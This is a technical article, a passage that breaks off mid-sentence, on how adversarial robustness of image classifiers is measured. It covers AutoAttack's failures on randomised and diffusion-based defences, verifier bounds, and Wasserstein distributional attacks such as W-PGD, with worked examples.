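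AutoAttack also exposed several weak evaluations when it appeared in 2020. Croce and Hein ran it on nine randomised defences, averaging 20 gradients at each step, and measured lower accuracy than originally reported for all nine. The difference exceeded 10 points for seven of them and 25 points for three. The accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network by Grathwohl and colleagues fell from a reported 72.6% to 47.97% at 4/255. The individual attacks gave very different results on that network. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 49.10% accuracy, FAB 78.87% and Square Attack 89.32%. Their results are much closer together on ordinary adversarially trained networks, so a spread this wide is a reason to distrust all of them.

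### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

AutoAttack badly overestimated the robustness of "Ensemble everything everywhere" by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, the defence that fell from 61.8% to 10.9%. Croce and Hein had concluded that AutoAttack was suitable for randomised defences too. The defence stacks noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and reads class scores from several layers of the network. A rule called CrossMax then combines the layers' scores. It subtracts each layer's highest score from that layer's scores, then subtracts each class's highest resulting score across layers from that class's scores, and returns the third-highest value for each class.

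There were decent reasons to believe the defense worked. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was high but not implausible. An unlimited attack that started from a blank image and targeted the class "cat" produced an image with cat-like features. Researchers had previously seen this with robust networks, and it suggested that the gradients were useful.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) trained the defence with its public code and attacked it on 100 test images from each dataset. Each "plus" row below adds a change to the row before it.

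| Attack at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, as the defence's authors ran it | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Plus: attack a copy that averages the layers, then reuse the images | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Plus: average gradients over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Plus: more steps, more averaging and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
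| Combined with a similar attack built on Auto-PGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Plain PGD beat AutoAttack, probably because its many steps averaged out more of the noise. Of the later changes, replacing CrossMax with an average strengthened the attack most. Many images that fooled the averaging copy also fooled the original network, which they should not have done if CrossMax had made it robust. CrossMax had therefore mainly been making errors harder to find. Accuracy typically varies by two or three points between runs, far too little to explain the fall in accuracy under these attacks.

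Two existing tests would have revealed this. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues plotted the loss over a small plane around an image and found many spikes, which largely disappeared when they fixed the random noise. They also ran a test by Zimmermann and colleagues, in which the evaluator retrains the network's last layer so that every image has an error nearby. The original attack code found an error only 60% of the time, even though one always existed.

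The first version of the re-evaluation also had a bug. It ran several attacks in sequence and measured each one's limit from the previous attack's output instead of the original image, so the total change could grow to several times 8/255. Fort found the bug, and the figures above are corrected. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy only if the altered images stay within ε, so the team saved the final images from the corrected PGD attack and checked them with a separate program.

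RobustBench does not admit randomised defences, so this failure has little bearing on its rankings. It matters more for papers that report only an AutoAttack figure for a randomised defence.

### Purification with diffusion models

Diffusion purification has been harder to evaluate. This defence adds random noise to an image, removes it with a diffusion model (a network trained to turn noise into realistic pictures), and then classifies the result. The paper that introduced DiffPure, one such defence, reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack with estimated gradients. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites a later estimate of about 46.84%, obtained using PGD with full gradients averaged over the noise.

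BPDA does not help much here. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compares how different purifiers change a clean image. Blurring and JPEG compression barely change it, so computing the gradient as if they did nothing works well. Diffusion purifiers substantially change even clean images, so this approximation fails. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that a single direction averaged over all the random outcomes can also be ineffective, and their attack concentrates on the vulnerable outcomes.

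Randomness also makes it unclear what counts as an error. The definition of $A(\varepsilon)$ assumes that a classifier always gives the same image the same label. Suppose instead that a purifier fails on an altered image in a share $q$ of its runs. The image passes a single test with probability $1-q$, but an attacker who can submit it $n$ times succeeds at least once with probability $1-(1-q)^n$. With $q=0.2$, the image passes a single test 80% of the time, but an attacker with ten submissions succeeds at least once 89% of the time. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) attribute the high published figures to inaccurate gradients and to testing only one random purification. They report that the defence "collapses" once an evaluation allows for resubmission.

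Whether an evaluation should allow ten attempts depends on the system. A website that lets anyone upload the same picture repeatedly gives an attacker those attempts, while a camera at a barrier might not. Some of the fall in measured robustness may come from giving the attacker more attempts rather than from a better search.

*TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for DiffPure-EDM, a version of DiffPure, under DiffBreak's low-frequency attack. That attack aims to keep the image perceptually similar and does not use the standard norm limit, so comparing 0.0% with 46.84% does not show how many errors PGD missed.

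### When adversarial training goes wrong

Adversarial training can also produce masked gradients, especially when it uses a one-step attack to save time. The network can learn to resist that one step while still misclassifying other nearby inputs, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that CIFAR-10 networks trained this way at 8/255 had 84.89% clean accuracy and 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack. The paper's improved method avoids this collapse, but its networks score 51.31% under 50-step PGD and only 42.43% under AutoAttack.

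Fast training does not always leave such a gap. On the CIFAR-10 networks in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), the full AutoAttack suite found nothing that Auto-PGD had missed. The networks' average accuracy was 50.45% under AutoAttack and 50.44% under a second suite of strong attacks.

Standard attacks can also overestimate the robustness of networks trained with slower methods. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, reports that Li and colleagues traced overestimates for TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, to gradient masking under certain training settings. Xia and colleagues found a milder problem on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Some of PGD's failed attempts raised the cross-entropy loss at least as much as its successful ones, but spread the probability over many classes without putting any of them ahead of the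 correct one. This mismatch between loss and error, which Le and colleagues emphasise, can occur without gradient masking.

### Checks that use the network's structure

On small networks, researchers can do more than compare one gradient search with another. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which return their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The space of images therefore divides into a vast number of regions. Within each region the same neurons output zero, so the network is a linear function of the image.

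Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) describe an attack that uses the network's linearity within small regions of the input space in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*. The attack starts from a misclassified picture and looks for the smallest change to the original, in the Euclidean norm, that gives an error within the misclassified picture's linear region. It then samples points near the best result so far and repeats the calculation in their regions, up to 500 times per starting point. It does not follow the gradient of a loss, so masked gradients do not make it fail in the usual way.

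The largest difference was on MNIST, which consists of small grey images of handwritten digits. One network was adversarially trained for the maximum norm. At a Euclidean radius of 2.0, the best rival attack left it with 53.6% accuracy, while the region-by-region attack left it with 3.2%. Even with 10,000 random restarts, PGD missed about half of the possible errors.

On CIFAR-10, the new attack's advantage over the best rival was much smaller, never exceeding three points on any network in the paper. At the usual Euclidean radius of 0.5, it was within half a point of the best rival on both of the smaller adversarially trained networks, slightly ahead on one and slightly behind on the other. At a radius of 1.25, one of these networks kept 32.4% accuracy against PGD with 10,000 restarts, but only 13.0% against the new attack and 12.0% against an older attack by Carlini and Wagner. Using PGD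 alone could therefore overestimate accuracy under attack by twenty points, and a varied set of attacks gave a much better estimate.

A verifier can supply the missing lower bound. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks*, ran AutoAttack and two forms of PGD, each with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts, on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. They then tried to prove that the surviving images had no error within ε. If the verifier certifies a share $V$ of the test set and a share $U$ remains undecided, then

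$$V\le A(\varepsilon)\le V+U.$$

The accuracy under attack is the upper end, so it can be too high by at most $U$. The percentages below follow from their counts.

| Network and training | ε | Proved robust, $V$ | Accuracy under attack, $V+U$ | Undecided images | Errors found later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, adversarial | 2/255 | 47.48% | 48.99% | 151 | 3 |
| D, adversarial | 2/255 | 49.65% | 52.30% | 265 | 1 |
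| E, adversarial | 2/255 | 44.35% | 53.49% | 914 | 6 |
| F, ordinary | 2/255 | 9.00% | 21.07% | 1,207 | 26 |
| G, for certification | 2/255 | 50.15% | 50.15% | 0 | – |
| H, for certification | 8/255 | 22.43% | 22.44% | 1 | – |

The attacks succeeded on every image that had an error within the radius for network G, and missed at most one for network H. But training for certification makes a network easier to analyse, and probably easier to attack thoroughly.

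The last column comes from a branch-and-bound attack on the undecided images. It works like this:

1. Pick some neurons and split the problem into cases, with each neuron either on or off.
2. In each case, compute a lower bound on the correct class's lead. If it is above zero, no error exists there, and the attack discards the case.
3. Keep a limited number of the remaining cases, favouring those with the lowest bounds, and split them again.
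4. Hand the most promising cases, which now have far fewer free neurons, to an exact solver.
5. Meanwhile, take the near misses from ordinary attacks, free the neurons on which they disagree, and let the solver search around them.

With up to an hour per image, this attack found 36 new errors on networks C to F. Six other attacks, some with many more steps than usual, together found one on the same images. So ordinary searches do miss some errors, as their similarity would suggest. But the 36 errors lower each network's accuracy by only 0.01 to 0.26 points, and most were on the network without adversarial training.

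The other 908 undecided images on network E may or may not be robust. The attack found errors on only 6 of 914, compared with 20 of 47 on a small MNIST network, but E is harder to search, so the attack may have missed some errors. Other images may be robust even though the verifier could not certify them. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) notes that fast, incomplete verifiers fail to certify some images that complete ones can prove robust.

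Certification research still uses fairly small networks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), for example, reports both certified and AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a seven-layer network. Even a proof of robustness depends on the arithmetic of the machine that runs the classifier. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes a deliberately sabotaged MNIST network whose accuracy was 98.11% at one numerical precision and 0.11% at another. Leading verifiers did not cover every such case. An accidental drop that large seems unlikely in an ordinary network.

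### How general the error is

Finite attacks can only err by overestimating robust accuracy, so their errors do not cancel out when averaged over many networks. In that limited sense, published robust accuracies are systematically too high. The size of the error depends heavily on how the defence works, and ranges from about fifty percentage points for "Ensemble everything everywhere" to nothing for network G.

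Uesato and colleagues could largely predict from a defence's design whether the original attacks would miss errors. They expected this of several defences, and stronger attacks reduced the accuracy of each to 10% or less. They did not expect it of adversarial training, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images and did worse than PGD overall.

AutoAttack itself was badly wrong on "Ensemble everything everywhere" and DiffPure, which both involve randomness. For deterministic CIFAR networks with ordinary adversarial training, its confirmed errors are mostly a few tenths of a point or less. This evidence is biased because researchers design adaptive attacks mainly for defences they already suspect, and few networks on RobustBench have been tested with one. AutoAttack could have large undetected errors on some of them, but little evidence supports the general claim that it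 greatly overestimates robustness at a fixed radius.

Taking a few points off every figure would not correct the error, because the error can reverse which of two models looks more robust. With an accuracy of 61.8% under the standard attacks, "Ensemble everything everywhere" would have looked far more robust than the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, which scores 44.04% under AutoAttack, but it is far less robust because stronger attacks reduce its accuracy to 10.9%.

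## Limiting the average change instead of the change to each image

Even if an attack found every error within ε of every test image, so that the published figure equalled the true pointwise robust accuracy $A(\varepsilon)$, Le and colleagues' average limit could give a lower figure. An exact formula gives the difference, and it depends on the classifier only through the distance from each test image to its nearest misclassified version.

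### The distance between two test sets

Treat the test set as a distribution $P$ that puts weight 1/N on each labelled image $(x_i,y_i)$, and the attacker's altered set as another distribution $Q$. A transport plan π turns one into the other, with $\pi_{ij}$ the weight that goes from original image $i$ to altered image $j$. The Wasserstein distance of order $p$, for $p\ge1$, is the cost of the cheapest plan:

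$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\min_{\pi}\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}\,c_{ij}^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p},\qquad c_{ij}=\begin{cases}\|x_i-x'_j\| & \text{if } y_i=y'_j\\ \infty & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The infinite cost keeps the labels fixed. Without it, an attacker could leave a picture of a frog unchanged, relabel it "truck" and count the classifier's correct answer as an error. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, use this cost because their attacker changes only pixels. They describe $p$ as setting how flexibly the attacker can spread the changes across images, and the norm as setting how flexibly it can spread them across pixels. The two are chosen independently, so a limit of 8/255 in the maximum norm can be combined with any $p$.

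The order determines how heavily large changes to an image count. If an attacker leaves one of two images unchanged and moves the other by 16 brightness levels, the distance between the original and altered sets is 8 at order 1, about 11.3 at order 2 and 16 at order ∞. A limit of 8 therefore allows this change only at order 1.

At $p=\infty$, only the longest move in a plan counts, so $W_\infty(P,Q)\le\varepsilon$ means that some plan moves no weight further than ε. This restores the pointwise limit. The attacker can still split one image's weight among several altered versions, but gains nothing by it. If a misclassified version exists within ε, moving all the weight there does the most damage, and if none exists, no split produces an error. Under the worst $Q$, the classifier therefore fails on exactly the images that have a misclassified version within ε, and accuracy falls to $A(\varepsilon)$.

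Write $A_p(\varepsilon)$ for Wasserstein robust accuracy at order $p$, the lowest accuracy on any $Q$ with $W_p(P,Q)\le\varepsilon$. Then $A_\infty(\varepsilon)=A(\varepsilon)$, and lower orders can only give lower figures. For any plan and any two orders $p\le q$, the power-mean inequality gives

$$\Big(\sum\pi_{ij}\,c_{ij}^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}\le\Big(\sum\pi_{ij}\,c_{ij}^{\,q}\Big)^{1/q}\le\max_{\pi_{ij}>0}c_{ij}.$$

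Apply this to the plan that is cheapest at order $q$. Its cost at order $p$ is no higher, and the cheapest plan at order $p$ may be cheaper still, so $W_p\le W_q$. The limit at order $p$ therefore permits everything that the limit at order $q$ does:

$$A_1(\varepsilon)\le A_2(\varepsilon)\le A_\infty(\varepsilon)=A(\varepsilon).$$

The first version of Le and colleagues' paper reverses the inequality between the distances, but its conclusion about which order permits more attacks is correct.

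### The exact worst case

Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, worked out the lowest possible accuracy under an average limit. Their starting point is the distance to error of each image,

$$d_i=\min\big\{\|x'-x_i\| \;:\; x'\in[0,1]^{3072},\ C(x')\ne y_i\big\},$$

which is zero if the classifier already gets the image wrong. (Counting a tie between the top two classes as an error ensures that a smallest change exists.)

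Take any altered test set, and let $v_i$ be the weight from image $i$ that ends up on misclassified pictures. All of that weight has moved at least $d_i$, so the plan costs at least $\sum v_i d_i^{\,p}$, and this sum must not exceed $\varepsilon^p$. Conversely, for any weights that satisfy the condition, the attacker can build a permitted test set by moving $v_i$ to the nearest error and leaving the rest of image $i$ in place. The highest possible error rate is therefore the solution of a small linear program:

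$$1-A_p(\varepsilon)=\max_{v}\ \sum_{i=1}^N v_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^N v_i\,d_i^{\,p}\le\varepsilon^p,\quad 0\le v_i\le\tfrac1N.$$

The network's complicated geometry in 3,072 dimensions has dropped out, and only N distances remain.

This is a fractional knapsack problem, in which someone fills a sack of fixed capacity with goods that can be cut into pieces. Each image is worth one error, but images farther from an error use more of the attacker's budget. The best strategy is to flip the nearest images first, where flipping an image means moving its weight to its nearest misclassified version. To see why, suppose an attacker has flipped some of a distant image while part of a nearer one remains unflipped. Shifting a little of the flipped weight from the distant image to the nearer one keeps the number of errors the same and frees some of the budget for more errors.

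Ho-Nguyen and Wright state the result for a general cost function, so it covers every finite order p when the cost is the p-th power of the norm.

The nearest-first rule usually ends by flipping a fraction of one image, meaning that the attacker alters that image with a probability equal to the fraction. If an evaluator allows only whole images, the attacker loses just this last fraction, which is less than a hundredth of a percentage point on a CIFAR test set.

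### Ten images

Suppose ten test images have distances to error of 0, 2, 4, 6, 9, 10, 12, 15, 20 and 40 brightness levels, and let ε be 8. The classifier already gets the first image wrong, so clean accuracy is 90%. At order 1, the mean distance moved can be at most 8, so the ten distances can total at most 80. At order 2, the mean squared distance can be at most 64, so the squared distances can total at most 640.

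| Distance to error | Error within 8? | Total distance so far (limit 80) | Total squared distance so far (limit 640) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | yes | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | yes | 6 | 20 |
| 6 | yes | 12 | 56 |
| 9 | no | 21 | 137 |
| 10 | no | 31 | 237 |
| 12 | no | 43 | 381 |
| 15 | no | 58 | 606 |
| 20 | no | 78 | 1,006 |
| 40 | no | 118 | 2,606 |

Under the pointwise limit, four images become or remain errors, and accuracy is 60%.

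At order 2, the attacker uses 606 units to cause errors on the first eight images. The remaining 34 units are 8.5% of the 400 needed for the ninth, which brings the total to 8.085 errors out of ten and the accuracy to 19.15%.

At order 1 the first nine images cost 78, and the last 2 units pay for a twentieth of the tenth. Accuracy is 9.5%.

The extra errors come from budget that the pointwise attacker cannot use. At order 1, the four pointwise errors use 12 of the 80 units. Of the remaining 68, 20 are left over from those four images, which need only 0, 2, 4 and 6 of the 8 levels each is allowed. The other 48 are allotted to the six images whose nearest error is more than 8 levels away, so the attacker cannot flip them. An average limit lets the attacker pool all 68 units. That is enough to flip the five images at distances 9 to 20, which need 66 together, and leaves a small part of what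 the last image needs. At order 2 the unused share is even larger, 584 units out of 640, but large changes use much more of the budget. Flipping the image at distance 20 takes 400 units, compared with 20 at order 1.

A dual formula from Ho-Nguyen and Wright gives a check on these figures. Adapted to order $p$, it is

$$1-A_p(\varepsilon)=\min_{t\ge0}\Big\{t\,\varepsilon^p+\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\max\big(0,\,1-t\,d_i^{\,p}\big)\Big\}.$$

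The variable $t$ weights the budget, and every value of $t$ gives an upper limit on the error rate. At order 1 with $t=1/40$, the two terms are 0.2 and 0.705, so no attacker can cause an error rate above 90.5%. The nearest-first attacker reaches exactly this limit.

The pointwise attacker leaves some of the mean budget unused on every classifier with nonzero pointwise robust accuracy. It flips a share $1-A(\varepsilon)$ of the images and uses at most $\varepsilon^p$ on each, so at least $A(\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon^p$ of the budget remains. Unless the surviving images have no misclassified version anywhere, the remainder is enough for at least part of another error, so $A_p(\varepsilon)$ is strictly below $A(\varepsilon)$ at every finite order. We can therefore learn about a particular network from the size of the gap, but not from its existence.

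The average limit also doesn't cap how far any one image can move. In the example at order 1, the attacker moves one image by 20 levels and a twentieth of another's weight by 40, five times the pointwise radius. But by Markov's inequality, the share of the test set's weight that moves by $r$ or more is at most $(\varepsilon/r)^p$ at order $p$. With ε at 8/255 in the maximum norm, up to 6.3% of the weight can move by half the brightness range at order 1, but only 0.4% at order 2. At roughly that distance, an attacker can turn an image into Mądry and colleagues' uniform grey square. A few of the errors at order 1 could therefore be on pictures that no longer show anything, and many more could be on pictures that have changed visibly. Order 2 limits both much more tightly.

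### Everything needed is in the robustness curve

The robustness curve plots pointwise robust accuracy against the radius. Its height at radius $r$ is the share of images whose distance to error is greater than $r$, so the full curve contains every $d_i$ and therefore determines $A_p(\varepsilon)$.

At order 1 the rule is geometric. As the attacker flips the nearest images first, accuracy moves down from its clean value. Each thin horizontal slice of accuracy costs its thickness times the radius at which the curve passes that height. The slices add up to the area between the curve and a horizontal line at the accuracy reached so far. The attacker has to stop when this area equals ε. For other orders, the same argument applies to a plot against $r^p$, with an area of $\varepsilon^p$. If $h$ stands for $A_p(\varepsilon)$,

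$$\int_0^\infty \max\{A(r)-h,\,0\}\;p\,r^{p-1}\,dr=\varepsilon^p.$$

If the total area under the curve is smaller than $\varepsilon^p$, accuracy is zero. At order 1, this happens once ε exceeds the mean distance to error. The ten images have a mean distance of 11.8 levels, so an order-1 attacker with that budget reduces accuracy to zero, while a pointwise attacker with the same radius reduces it to 40%.

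An evaluator who has measured the whole curve can thus work out Wasserstein robust accuracy for any order and budget without running another attack. A single figure at 8/255 isn't enough, because it does not show how far beyond the radius the surviving images lie. Compare the ten-image classifier with another whose distances are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 7, and then 30 for each of the other five images:

| Accuracy at ε = 8 | First classifier | Second classifier |
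|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | 90% |
| Pointwise | 60% | 50% |
| Order 2 | 19.15% | 44.1% |
| Order 1 | 9.5% | 29.7% |

The first classifier ranks higher under the pointwise limit because one more of its images needs a change of more than 8 levels to be misclassified. The second ranks higher under both average limits because the images that survive the pointwise limit need much larger changes. Which ranking is right depends on whether changes of 10 or 20 levels matter to the user.

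When a real attack finds a misclassified picture, it shows only that $d_i$ is no larger than the change it made. Overestimated distances make errors appear to use more of the budget than they need, so the computed accuracy is again an upper bound, now on $A_p(\varepsilon)$. Putting certified distances through the same knapsack gives a lower bound. There is evidence that standard attacks find nearly all errors within 8/255 on ordinary adversarially trained networks, but it does not show how accurate the longer distances are. Under an average limit, an attack that finds an error at 20 levels when one exists at 12 uses more of the budget than necessary, even though both errors lie outside the pointwise radius.

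Ho-Nguyen and Wright give the order-1 figure another reading, with a measure from finance. Conditional value-at-risk is the average outcome over the worst share ρ of cases. Here a bad outcome is a short distance to error, so the measure is the mean distance among the nearest share ρ of the images. They prove that, for ρ between 0 and 1,

$$1-A_1(\varepsilon)\le\rho\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \rho\times(\text{mean distance of the nearest share }\rho)\ge\varepsilon.$$

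In the example, the nearest 90.5% of the weight has a mean distance of about 8.84 levels, and 0.905 times 8.84 is 8. The pointwise figure depends only on how many distances fall below ε, while the order-1 figure depends on the average of the shortest distances, so it also changes when an image's distance increases from 2 levels to 6.

They wanted a better training objective rather than a way to evaluate finished networks, and their result makes the average limit useful even without an attacker. When ε is small enough, the best classifier at order 1 is one that makes the fewest errors on the data and, among those, keeps its nearest correctly classified point as far as possible from an error. A pointwise objective with a small ε scores two classifiers equally if both keep every point further than ε from an error. However, with N equally weighted images, ε is small enough only when it is less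 than 1/N of that largest achievable distance, which for a test set of 10,000 images is far below any radius in use. When ε is larger, their objective instead maximises the mean distance over a share of the nearest images.

### Why counting errors makes the gap so large

The choice of order affects an error count much more than it affects a bound on a smooth loss. Suppose a loss has a Lipschitz constant $L$, so moving an image by a distance $r$ changes its loss by at most $Lr$. Under a limit of ε at any order, the mean distance moved is at most ε, so the mean loss rises by at most $L\varepsilon$, whether the attacker is pointwise or order-1.

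Le and colleagues noted in the first version of their paper that many robustness certificates bound the loss in this way at order 1, whereas attacks searched only the smaller set allowed at order ∞. They saw this mismatch as a reason to build attacks for order 1. Their point about comparing certificates with attacks is fair, but a certificate on the mean loss does not directly show how many images an attacker can cause to be misclassified.

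An error count has no Lipschitz constant, because an image right next to a decision boundary becomes an error after an arbitrarily small move. The consequences are easiest to see when the robustness curve is a straight line. Let $a$ be the accuracy lost under the pointwise limit at radius ε. The nearest share $s$ of images that are initially correct then extends to a distance of $s\varepsilon/a$, and flipping all of it costs

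$$\int_0^s\Big(\frac{u\,\varepsilon}{a}\Big)^p du=\frac{s^{p+1}\varepsilon^p}{(p+1)\,a^p}.$$

Setting this equal to $\varepsilon^p$ gives the accuracy lost under the average limit:

$$s=\big((p+1)\,a^p\big)^{1/(p+1)}.$$

If the pointwise attacker lowers accuracy by 5 points, the order-2 attacker lowers it by 19.6 and the order-1 attacker by 31.6, provided the line stays straight out to 3.9ε and 6.3ε respectively. The order-1 loss is $\sqrt{2a}$, where $a$ is the pointwise loss as a fraction, so the ratio of the order-1 loss to the pointwise loss grows without limit as the radius shrinks. In this example, the order-1 limit multiplies the loss by about six even though the classifier has no hidden weakness and its errors are spread as evenly as possible.

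### Giving every image the same split

The attack in the first version of Le and colleagues' paper divided its budget by a simpler rule, which needs no distances. Choose a number $\kappa\ge1$. Leave a share $1-1/\kappa$ of every image's weight in place, and move the remaining $1/\kappa$ by up to $\kappa^{1/p}\varepsilon$. The cost is at most

$$\frac1\kappa\big(\kappa^{1/p}\varepsilon\big)^p=\varepsilon^p,$$

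so the altered test set meets the limit. Le and colleagues used order 1, where the larger radius is κε, and their main experiments set κ to 2. Half of each image's weight then stays where it is, and the other half can move twice as far as usual. If the search for errors is perfect, accuracy under this uniform split is

$$\Big(1-\frac1\kappa\Big)A(0)+\frac1\kappa\,A\big(\kappa^{1/p}\varepsilon\big).$$

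With κ = 1 it is the ordinary pointwise attack. With κ = 2 at order 1, the split does more damage than the pointwise attack exactly when

$$A(\varepsilon)>\frac{A(0)+A(2\varepsilon)}2.$$

In other words, the classifier must lose more accuracy between ε and 2ε than between 0 and ε. On a plot of the robustness curve, the point at ε must lie above the straight line joining the points at 0 and 2ε. For other values of κ, the line ends at κε instead of 2ε. For other orders p, the same test applies with the curve plotted against $r^p$.

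The ten images pass this test at order 1. Accuracy is 90% on clean images and 20% at 16 levels, so splitting the weight equally between the two gives 55%, compared with 60% for the pointwise attack. Leaving half the weight in place raises accuracy by 15 points, half of the 30-point drop that the pointwise attack caused. Moving the other half to 16 levels lowers accuracy by 20 points, because it causes errors on four more images, at distances 9, 10, 12 and 15.

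At order 2, the larger radius is only 8√2, or about 11.3 levels. Perturbing half the images by this much now causes just two more misclassifications, which lowers accuracy by 10 points, while leaving the other half unchanged still raises it by 15. Accuracy rises to 65% overall, so the split attack is weaker than the pointwise attack.

Adjusting κ helps only a little. At order 1, the lowest accuracy that any uniform split can reach on these images is 50%, with κ at 1.25 or 1.5, while the exact worst case is 9.5%. At order 2, the lowest is 58%, with κ at about 1.56, while the exact worst case is 19.15%. The split allows the same radius for an image 2 levels from an error as for one 40 levels away, and it fails to flip part of the images that need the least change. At order 1 with κ = 2, the attack uses only 29 of its 80 units if the moving weight stops at the nearest error. An attack with an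 average limit gets most of its strength from sorting the images by distance, which a uniform split does not do.

The ordering $A_1\le A$ holds even when a particular split does worse than the pointwise attack, since the order-1 attacker can use the pointwise attack instead. In the first version of Le and colleagues' paper, κ = 2 lowered accuracy further than κ = 1 on all the CIFAR-10 networks they tested, but gave higher accuracy on all three CIFAR-100 networks. If the searches at both radii were about equally thorough, those three networks lose more accuracy between radius 0 and 8/255 than between 8/255 and 16/255. In February 2026, Le and colleagues gave each image its own κ so that their attack could flip the nearest images first.

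## How distributional attacks are built

If an evaluator knows every image's distance to error, the nearest-first rule gives the worst case under an average limit. Nobody knows those distances for a real network, so an attacker must search for misclassified pictures and decide how to divide the budget among the images. Some published attacks divide it so badly that they leave accuracy higher than AutoAttack does, even though the average limit permits every pointwise attack.

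### An early attack that kept the pointwise limit

In *Distributionally Adversarial Attack*, Zheng, Chen and Ren (2018) treated all the altered images as samples from one distribution and tried to raise the average loss over that distribution. Their attack, DAA, computes a loss gradient for each image as PGD does, but adds a term that depends on where the other altered images are. It then moves each image by a fixed step and clips the result to within ε of the original.

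Because of the clipping, DAA permits exactly the same changes as PGD. Its extra term can help the search find errors but cannot create new ones, because whether an image has an error within ε does not depend on any other image. DAA's results therefore belong with those of pointwise attacks, despite its name. DAA took first place on the public leaderboard for attacks on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, reducing accuracy to 44.71% at 8/255. AutoAttack, which treats every image separately, later reduced accuracy to 44.04% on what appears to be the same network.

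### W-PGD: sharing the budget by gradient size

W-PGD was the first attack to take advantage of a limit on the average perturbation size rather than on the size of each perturbation. Bai and colleagues point out that earlier papers used distributional limits to motivate new training methods but tested the trained networks with pointwise attacks.

W-PGD comes from asking how an attacker with a very small budget can raise the mean loss fastest. Let $G_i$ be the size of the loss gradient at image $i$: the sum of the absolute values of its entries if the attack uses the maximum norm, or its Euclidean length if the attack uses the Euclidean norm. Moving image $i$ by a small distance $r_i$ in the best direction raises its loss by about $r_iG_i$. The attacker's problem is then

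$$\max_{r\ge0}\ \frac1N\sum_i r_iG_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1N\sum_i r_i^{\,p}\le\varepsilon^p.$$

At the best solution, the last unit of budget must buy the same increase in loss on every image. Moving image $i$ slightly further gains loss in proportion to $G_i$ and uses budget in proportion to $r_i^{\,p-1}$, so the ratio of the two must be equal across images. This gives

$$r_i=\varepsilon\Big(\frac{G_i}{\Upsilon}\Big)^{1/(p-1)},\qquad \Upsilon=\Big(\frac1N\sum_iG_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/q},\qquad q=\frac{p}{p-1},$$

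and the mean loss rises by about $\varepsilon\Upsilon$. Bai and colleagues obtain the same formula from a general theorem on the sensitivity of worst-case losses to the radius.

At order 2, each image moves in proportion to its gradient size. With three images of gradient sizes 1, 2 and 2 and a budget of 8 brightness levels, the formula moves them by about 4.6, 9.2 and 9.2 levels. As the order $p$ grows, the exponent approaches zero and every image moves by ε, which is the pointwise attack. As $p$ falls towards 1, a growing share of the budget goes to the image with the largest gradient. The formula does not apply at order 1, and Bai and colleagues ran the attack only at order 2.

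A real budget is too large for a single step, because the gradient changes along the way. W-PGD therefore repeats small steps, 50 of them in the published experiments:

1. Compute the loss gradient at the current version of every test image, and combine their sizes into Υ.
2. Move each image by $\alpha\,(G_i/\Upsilon)^{1/(p-1)}$ in the direction that raises its loss fastest, where α is the step size.
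3. Measure the distance between the original and altered test sets. If it exceeds ε, shrink all the perturbations by the same factor until it equals ε.
4. After the last step, return the altered test set, with one picture for each original.

Computing the exact Wasserstein distance in step 3 requires finding the matching between altered pictures and originals that gives the smallest overall distance. That takes too much computation to repeat at every step, so Bai and colleagues always match each picture to its own original. This cannot let the attack exceed its limit, because the exact distance is never larger than the distance this matching gives. It probably weakens the attack very little, because two different photographs are usually much further apart than a photograph and its altered version.

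### Why the loss has to stop at an error

The formula continues to perturb images that are already misclassified. This is harmless in a pointwise attack, where each image has its own limit. It is a serious problem under an average limit, because it uses up perturbation that could have caused new errors on other images.

Cross-entropy makes this worse, since its gradient tends to be largest on images the network gets badly wrong. Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 on one image, 0.6 on another and 0.05 on a third. If the logits are equally sensitive to the pixels on all three, the gradient sizes are in the ratio 0.01 to 0.4 to 0.95. At order 2 with a budget of 8 levels, the first-order rule moves the images by about 0.1, 5.4 and 12.8 levels, so 85% of the squared budget goes to the image that was already wrong.

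Bai and colleagues' remedy is the rectified DLR loss, or ReDLR. It equals the ordinary DLR loss while the label is right and zero once it is wrong:

$$\mathrm{ReDLR}(x,y)=\min\{0,\ \mathrm{DLR}(x,y)\}.$$

A misclassified image then has no gradient, so step 2 leaves it where it is. Step 3 may still pull it back towards its original, which recovers some budget if the image had moved further than necessary. If the image crosses back over the boundary, its gradient returns and the attack pushes it out again.

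The choice of loss decides whether W-PGD works at all. Bai and colleagues give these average accuracies for leading CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench:

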